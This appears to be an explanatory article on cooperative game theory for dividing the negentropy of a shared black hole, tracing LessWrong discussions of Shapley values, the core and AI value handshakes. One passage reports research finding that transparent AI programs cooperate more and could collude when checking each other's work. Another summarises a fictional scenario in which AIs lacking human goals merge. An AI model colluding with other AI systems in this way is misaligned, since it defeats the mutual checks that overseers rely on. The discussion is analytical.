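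Vohra and Ray also ask which threats are credible. If Alice and Bob left, they would have to divide their 400 bits by the same kind of rule and would get 200 each. Leaving is then attractive only if both have less than 200, so giving one of them 200 is enough to prevent it. In this game, their second version gives one large owner 200 bits, the other 170 and Eve 71. This division treats identical owners differently and isn't in the core. It also seems unstable. If Bob is the one with 170, he could offer Alice 210 of the 400 bits to leave with him and keep 190 for himself. The theory excludes this offer because it requires every coalition to follow the bargaining rule, but owners who can sign any contract have no obvious reason to follow it.

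It's also unclear whether a private hole is really the fallback. Vohra and Ray distinguish what people get while they fail to agree from what they could get by walking out. If stalled talks yield nothing, and an owner has to walk out to use a private hole, the hole's value only sets a minimum for that owner's share and isn't subtracted before the split. With masses of 3 and 2, Alice and Bob would then get 12.5 bits each, because both prefer that to a hole of their own. With masses of 4 and 1, an equal split would leave Alice below the 16 bits she could have alone, so she would get exactly 16 and Bob 9. Černý asks of a similar example why the stronger player should cooperate at all. Splitting the surplus equally fits better if the owners expect failed talks to end in private holes, which is also closer to Nash's own definition of the zero point.

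### If a bit is not worth the same to everyone

All of these calculations treat bits like money. Dai raised this issue in the comments, where he asked why people should divide negentropy rather than the value they create by using it up, which might not be linear in negentropy.

Suppose that value is the logarithm of the number of bits, so that doubling someone's bits is always worth the same to them. With masses of 3 and 2, the Nash solution now maximizes

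$$\ln\frac{a}{9}\,\ln\frac{b}{4}, \qquad a+b=25,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the bits that Alice and Bob receive. The answer is about 15.4 for Alice and 9.6 for Bob. To see why it moves in Alice's favour, start from 15 and 10. Half a bit more would increase her gain in value by about 6.4%, while losing half a bit would reduce Bob's gain by about 5.6%, so the product goes up. The change is small because both of them have the same kind of preferences. If only Bob's value were logarithmic and Alice still cared about every bit equally, she would get about 16.1 and he would get 8.9. In Nash's model, someone whose extra bits quickly lose their value is also less willing to gamble on a breakdown, and ends up with a worse deal.

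The core stays the same. As long as everyone prefers more bits to fewer and coalitions can divide their bits freely, a coalition can make all its members better off only if it has more bits to share than they already receive. The Shapley value has a more basic problem because it is calculated from one number for each coalition. The total value that Alice and Bob create now depends on how they divide the bits, and adding their utilities means comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. One can still apply the Shapley value to the bits themselves, but equal gains in bits no longer mean equal gains in value.

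### Who owns the matter

Dai also asked why individuals should own matter at all. If they don't, he wrote, our intuitions about a fair division "would change drastically".

The numbers in the game depend on who owns the matter. Alice can get 9 bits alone only because she has the right to use 3 units of matter without asking anyone. If everyone owned all the matter jointly and using any of it required everyone's consent, Alice and Bob could get nothing alone and 25 bits together. The Shapley value and the Nash solution would then give each of them 12.5 bits, and the core would allow any split. Proportional division would not apply, because neither would own an individual mass. Cooperative game theory takes the initial ownership as given, so Bob's 10 bits are a fair share only if it was fair for him to begin with two fifths of the matter.

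### When coalitions affect each other

In the post, Dai remarked that cooperative game theory seemed much less well known than non-cooperative game theory. About ten years later, he returned to the thread and quoted a possible explanation from the economist Eric Maskin's *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?* (2016). Maskin thinks the reason may be that the characteristic function cannot represent the effects of outsiders' actions, which economists call externalities.

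Maskin gives an example with three players who can produce public goods. Players 1 and 2 can produce 12 together, players 1 and 3 can produce 13, players 2 and 3 can produce 14, and all three can produce 24. A player alone produces nothing, but gets 9 from free-riding if the other two cooperate. Suppose player 1 arrives first and tries to recruit the others. If player 2 refused, players 1 and 2 would compete for player 3. Player 1 would bid up to 4, the difference between 13 and the 9 from free-riding, and player 2 would bid up to 5. Player 2 would win with a bid of 4 and keep 10. Player 1 therefore has to offer player 2 at least 10 and player 3 the 9 available from free-riding, which leaves player 1 at most 5 of the 24. Player 1 does better by recruiting nobody and free-riding while the other two cooperate, so the players end up with 23 in total instead of the possible 24.

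Game theorists have models in which a coalition's value depends on how the outsiders are grouped. Maskin objects that the usual solutions for these models still assume that the grand coalition forms. In Vohra and Ray's more recent theory, it may not form. In their example of three countries that control pollution, each country does best if it leaves while the other two continue. To stay, the three countries would want a total of about 1% more than they can produce together, so a global agreement breaks down.

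Similarly, if nobody can stop an outsider from pointing radiators at a shared black hole, the outsider may prefer to keep their own matter and send their waste heat into the hole made from everyone else's.

Theft is a bigger problem for the theory. If Alice, Bob and Eve again have masses of 3, 2 and 1, and Alice and Bob can seize Eve's matter only by acting together, the pair is worth 36 bits instead of 25. Eve's value alone then depends on what the other two do: it is 1 bit if they stay apart and nothing if they unite. A common convention is to count only what a coalition can guarantee, which sets her value at zero. The Shapley values are then 20, 14 and 2, compared with 18, 12 and 6 without the threat. Eve loses two thirds of her share even if nobody takes anything from her. The new division isn't in the core either, because Alice and Bob get 34 bits between them but could take all 36.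 If Eve's value is set at 1 instead, the core is empty.

Eve may have a threat too. Alice and Bob can guarantee themselves only 9 bits without her, not 25, if she can scatter Bob's matter beyond recovery. If a coalition is valued by what it can guarantee, Eve gets credit for this power even if she would never use it. Nash's 1950 paper excludes both cases by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without that person's consent.

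## How the idea was applied to AIs that merge or share resources

Dai had encountered the same division problem among AIs exactly a year before the black-hole post. In *trade or merge?*, a message of 16 July 2008 to the SL4 mailing list on advanced artificial intelligence, Dai (2008) wrote that two AIs that want to cooperate are like two companies, which can either trade or merge.

### Two AIs build a third

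Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that some good deals fall through because each side lacks information the other has. A merger avoids some of these problems but brings agency costs, the losses caused by managers who don't fully share the owners' aims. Dai thought that AIs could avoid agency costs too. Two AIs would build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, check during construction that it does so, and hand over all their information and property to it. He expected this check to be much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. If he was right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one remained.

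Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves could all adopt the same combined utility function instead. They might need a trusted third party to verify the change, so Dai suspected that this process could stop when only two parties remained, because there would be no third party to verify it.

The message doesn't explain how to choose the weights, which determine what each AI gets from the merger. Suppose Alice and Bob are AIs with masses of 3 and 2, and each one's utility is the logarithm of the number of bits it gets. A merged AI that gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's a weight of 0.4 will divide the 25 bits into 15 for Alice and 10 for Bob, which is the Shapley division. But if Alice and Bob each value every bit equally, no weights lead to that division. With unequal weights, the merged AI gives all 25 bits to whoever has the larger weight, and with equal weights it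 is indifferent between all divisions. To get the Shapley division, Alice and Bob would have to specify the shares directly in the merged AI's goals.

LessWrong users call such a merger a "value handshake". A common suggestion is to weight each side by its chance of winning a war, but one reader objected that a small difference in power can greatly change that chance. For example, if Alice's advantage of 3 to 2 in mass made her almost certain to win, she would get nearly all the weight.

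Dai's comparison with companies reappears in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Two AIs that don't share human goals carry out something like a "corporate merger" so that neither can betray the other, forming a new entity from hundreds of thousands of copies of both. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, a treaty-enforcing AI later limits one of the two to 25% of the resources in space and the other to 50%, and leaves the rest to humans. A fixed split like this avoids the problem with weights.

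Dai wrote in July 2009 that his SL4 ideas had been an attempt to reinvent parts of cooperative game theory. He had discovered the existing theory through comments by Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong participant.

### A geometric rule

Six days after the black-hole post, the LessWrong user cousin_it published "Fairness and Geometry", crediting Dai's introduction as part of what prompted it. The post is about how AIs that know each other's source code should play games in which their positions differ. In it, cousin_it assumed that such AIs could enforce any outcome they agreed on, and looked for a rule to select a fair one.

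The rule treats each outcome of a game as a point, with one coordinate for each player's utility. Random mixtures of outcomes fill the space between the points. The Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, lie on the outer surface. Each player gets a "bargaining power" inversely proportional to the range of utilities they could receive on that surface. The fair outcome is the one with the largest sum of utilities, each multiplied by its player's power. Doubling the scale of a player's utility halves their power, so the choice stays the same. These powers are, in effect, the weights for Dai's merger.

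It can't determine how to divide the negentropy, though. Alice and Bob have equal power because each could get anything from 0 to 25 bits, and every division has the same total. cousin_it acknowledged this gap for the similar case of two people who divide a dollar and care equally about every cent.

Dai found a more serious problem with the rule, which depends only on the Pareto frontier. If one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma gets a third option that is not Pareto-optimal but guarantees them more than the rule awards, the frontier doesn't change, so the award doesn't either. The player will then take the new option instead of the award.

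The black-hole game shows that no rule of this kind can work. If Alice has a mass of 4 and Bob has a mass of 1, Alice can get 16 bits alone. If the masses are swapped, Bob can. In both cases, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are all the ways to divide 25 bits, so a rule that depends only on these outcomes must give Alice the same share. But that share must be at least 16 bits to keep Alice in the pool in the first case, and at most 9 to keep Bob in it in the second.

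Dai pointed cousin_it to a stability condition of Nesov's that turned out to be the core from cooperative game theory. cousin_it called this objection "pretty conclusive" and gave up the geometric approach.

### Freaky Fairness

cousin_it's next attempt, on 25 July 2009, used the Shapley value itself. In "Freaky Fairness", every player submits a program to play a game once, and the players can pay each other afterwards. Each program receives the source code of all the others and then chooses a move. The proposed program works like this:

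1. It calculates the security value of every group of players, which is the most the group can guarantee itself on average, whatever the others do.
2. It sorts the other players into friends, whose source code is an exact copy of its own, and enemies, who are all the rest.
3. If there are no enemies, it calculates the Shapley value from the security values. It plays its part in the outcome with the highest total payoff, then makes payments so that everyone ends up with their Shapley share.
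4. If there are any enemies, it plays its part in holding their combined payoff down to their security value.

The program has to include random moves when it calculates security values. Without them, a group's value can depend on whether it commits before or after its opponents. In an example with six dollars to divide, one convention gave the first player slightly more than three dollars and the other gave slightly less. With random moves, the two values always agree.

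If Alice, Bob and Eve have masses of 3, 2 and 1 and all submit this program, they get 18, 12 and 6 bits. Eve would get only 1 bit if she submitted something else. A reader asked why the remaining friends should punish an enemy when they could maximize their own profit. cousin_it replied that the game is played only once, so the threat has to be in the program from the start. In the black-hole game, Alice and Bob can punish Eve without losing anything, by leaving her out and sharing 25 bits.

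cousin_it thought that no group of players could gain by switching to other programs. In January 2011 benelliott, in *Freaky unfairness*, gave a counterexample. Three players each nominate somebody, possibly themselves. Anyone with at least two nominations wins $300, and if each player gets one nomination, nobody wins anything. A player alone can guarantee nothing, while any two can guarantee $300, so the Shapley value gives everyone $100. If one player switches to another program, the other two shut them out. But if two players switch, they can take the whole prize and keep $150 each.

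No other division would fix this. Each of the three pairs would need $300, or $900 in all. That total counts each player twice, so the three shares would have to add up to $450. There is only $300, so the core is empty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) also uses majority voting to show that some games have no stable division, and suggests using the nucleolus instead, which minimizes the largest complaint. By symmetry, the nucleolus again gives each player $100, and any pair can still get more by leaving out the third player.

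cousin_it accepted the refutation and added to the original post that the result was "way less applicable than I'd thought". Part of it survives. As a commenter on *Freaky unfairness* pointed out, the programs still form an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching alone. The stronger claim about groups also holds whenever the Shapley value is in the core. If the core contains only other divisions, the program can use one of those instead.

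The black-hole game does not have this problem because it is convex, so its Shapley value is in the core. The nomination game is not convex, since the second member of a group adds $300 and the third adds nothing.

Language-model agents can also use the Shapley value without reading each other's source code. In a fantasy battle from *Shapley-Coop* (2025), agents negotiate who should attack, heal or draw the enemy's fire. Afterwards they use the Shapley value as a guide to redistribute the rewards according to what each contributed. The battle is closer to Yudkowsky's corporation than to the black hole, because healing and damage have no common unit, as mass is for the black hole.

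### Reading source code or merging

In the discussion of Freaky Fairness, Dai suggested that it was simpler to think of the AIs as merging into one AI that runs the fair decision procedure, instead of reading each other's code and detecting friends and enemies. He thought the two methods could achieve the same things and needed the same technology, which he called "secure joint construction". An AI could prove its source code to a stranger only by rebuilding itself from scratch while the stranger watched, and two AIs would merge by building a new one while each watched the other.

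cousin_it asked for a model that somebody could program immediately, and Dai eventually supplied one. Each player sends a string of text to a trusted construction service, which builds one machine for every distinct string and uses the string as the machine's program. Players may then transfer their resources to the machine, which makes their moves for them in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In equilibrium, both players send the same program and transfer everything. The program cooperates if everyone has transferred their resources and defects otherwise. A player who sends a different program or keeps their resources therefore faces defection and can't do better than if both had defected.

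This supports Dai's comparison, but it assumes a service that nobody can corrupt, and the players must still agree on one exact program beforehand. Freaky Fairness has the same weakness. cousin_it joked that all future AIs would have to agree on whether to indent their code with tabs or spaces. Dai took the joke seriously because he didn't know how to teach an AI that such conventions shouldn't matter.

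In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) trace cooperation between exact copies to Moshe Tennenholtz's work of 2004, so the idea was not new in 2009. They also describe a program that doesn't need an identical partner. It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. If the length limit is large enough, two such programs cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. In experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs with more information about each other cooperated more. They consider this a danger when AIs are supposed to check each other's work, because the AIs could collude.

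Another method is for each program to simulate its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that occasionally cooperate without running a simulation, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. This method works for two players, but with three, each simulation usually starts two more, one for each other player, and the number can grow exponentially. A pool with many owners would need a method that avoids this growth.

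In a LessWrong thread about Thomas Schelling's work on conflict, a commenter noted another problem, which is that an AI able to prove its source code first could commit itself to an unfair deal. Suppose Bob proves that he will join the pool only if he gets 15.9 of the 25 bits. Alice would get 9.1 bits with him and 9 without him, so accepting seems to be her best choice. Another participant replied that this works only against agents who treat Bob's commitment as fixed. If Bob expects Alice to refuse such deals, he has no reason to commit himself to one.

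### What Dai concluded about the far future

The day after the black-hole post, a reader in another LessWrong thread asked why the idea of black holes as entropy dumps needed popularizing. Dai answered that it could change how people think about the future. He now thought it unlikely that the future would be dominated by an "everyone-for-himself" scenario like the one in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, where colonists race outwards through space and use up the resources they reach to go faster. Dai reasoned that if pooling matter is so valuable, there is also less need for drastic policies to prevent such a race.

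This gives the colonists a motive to cooperate, but it may not be strong enough. A pool benefits only colonists who can bring their matter to it, and those at the frontier may be too far away. They also have to trust each other before they give up their lead.

Dai also concluded that the universe could support far more life than Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste*, a paper on what is lost by delaying space colonization, because Bostrom had not considered quadratic negentropy. The energy in one solar mass, released as heat into today's 3-kelvin sky, is enough to erase about 6 × 10⁶⁹ bits. A black hole of that mass can hold about 24 million times as many bits, and the ratio grows in proportion to the mass pooled. But a cold hole absorbs heat extremely slowly, so most of these extra lives would have to wait an immense time. Dai was unsure of the ethical implications.

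In a 2010 LessWrong thread about the philosopher David Chalmers, a participant used the same premise to argue that a civilization that gathers its mass in one place would probably have more observers than one that spreads out. Such a civilization would be easier to control centrally, so many sets of values could come to dominate, depending on which arose first.

### When the parties disagree about fairness

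In 2009, Yudkowsky praised the Shapley value for giving a unique answer. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what to do if the other side believes in a different answer. The post doesn't mention the black-hole example.

Yudkowsky considers four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who always cooperate get 12 points each, and two who always defect get 8. Suppose the other player offers a deal worth 9 to Yudkowsky and 14 to themselves. He would rather refuse and take 8, because if he accepted, others would learn to make him the same offer. But he would accept a deal worth 10 to him and 11 to the other player. The other player still gets less than the fair 12, so they gain nothing by holding a self-serving idea of fairness.

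In the black-hole example, suppose Bob wants to divide the bits by mass, with 15 for Alice and 10 for himself, while Alice wants to divide them in proportion to what each could get alone, with about 17.3 for her and 7.7 for Bob. They could agree on 14.9 bits for her and 7.6 for him. Each gets slightly less than the other considers fair, and 2.5 bits go unused, but both do better than with private black holes.

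The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed in the comments that each player should get what the other thinks is fair, which here would give Alice 15 bits and Bob 7.7. This wastes slightly less, but Alice would get 15 bits no matter how little she thought Bob deserved. A commenter warned that an agent with even a slight preference for harming others would use this freedom to give Bob less, so a small penalty for unfair demands is worth the extra waste.

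### Threats

Freaky Fairness rewards players for being able to hurt each other. Suppose Bob acquires a weapon that could destroy all 9 bits Alice would have alone. Her security value falls to zero, and the program gives her 10.5 bits and Bob 14.5, even though he never uses the weapon.

In September 2022 the LessWrong user Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", to resist this kind of threat. Diffractor's post uses the Shapley value extensively but doesn't mention Dai's example. With two players, a coin toss decides who has the initiative. That player commits to a move and gives the other just enough to make cooperating as good as the other's best response to that move. The second player then proposes the best joint outcome, gives the first as much as the first could have extracted, and keeps the rest. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what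 they get under the two results of the toss.

In the black-hole game, suppose a coin toss gives one player the initiative, and that player can claim the whole shared hole. Alice gets 21 bits if she wins the toss and 9 if Bob does, which again averages to 15. Bob's weapon doesn't change this if he can only commit to firing it regardless of what she does. Every bit he destroys reduces what she could get by refusing, but it also reduces the total by one, so he can't get any more.

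Diffractor concedes that conditional threats still work. If Bob commits to fire only when Alice refuses to join, she gets nothing when he has the initiative, and her average falls to 10.5, the same as under Freaky Fairness. But a more harmful weapon gains him nothing further. Under Freaky Fairness, a weapon that could make Alice worse off than having no bits at all would lower her share without limit.

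For larger groups, Diffractor first tried combining the two-player rule with the Shapley value, but found that this could give players less than they could guarantee themselves. In the example, a bomb in a shared house will explode unless somebody pays it a dollar. The bomb counts as a player that loses 1 by not exploding. Almost every group is worse off with the bomb as a member, so the bomb's share is close to −1, and it explodes to get 0 instead. The final version avoids this by averaging over all possible orders of initiative among the players.

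A reader also objected that the ROSE value gives a baker one cent for a loaf he has already baked and can only sell or throw away, however much the customer wants it. He should have agreed on a price before baking. Black-hole owners face the same danger because nobody can take matter back out, so they should agree on the shares before they contribute anything.

### Cooperation without contact

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents too far apart to ever communicate. The paper builds on a 2017 proposal by Caspar Oesterheld, not on the negentropy game. If distant agents reason in similar ways, one agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate too. Treutlein shows that they all have to maximize the same weighted sum of utility functions to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. In the merger Dai described in 2008, the AIs build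 a third AI to maximize such a sum. Treutlein's agents can't build a joint AI, so each has to maximize the sum itself and guess the same weights as the others.

Putting all the utility functions on a common scale and adding them up can leave some agents worse off than if they had not cooperated. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a possible Schelling point, an option that agents choose independently because they expect others to choose it.

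The Nash solution isn't always stable, as the case of two large owners of matter and one small one showed. Treutlein proves that a stable division always exists if each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the others, provided that those outside a breakaway group still pursue their own goals efficiently. If the outsiders also stop cooperating with each other, there may be no stable division. The theorem doesn't cover the shared black hole, because the $2m_im_j$ bits that two owners create together depend on both of them and so can't be split into separate contributions. The pool is stable because it is convex.
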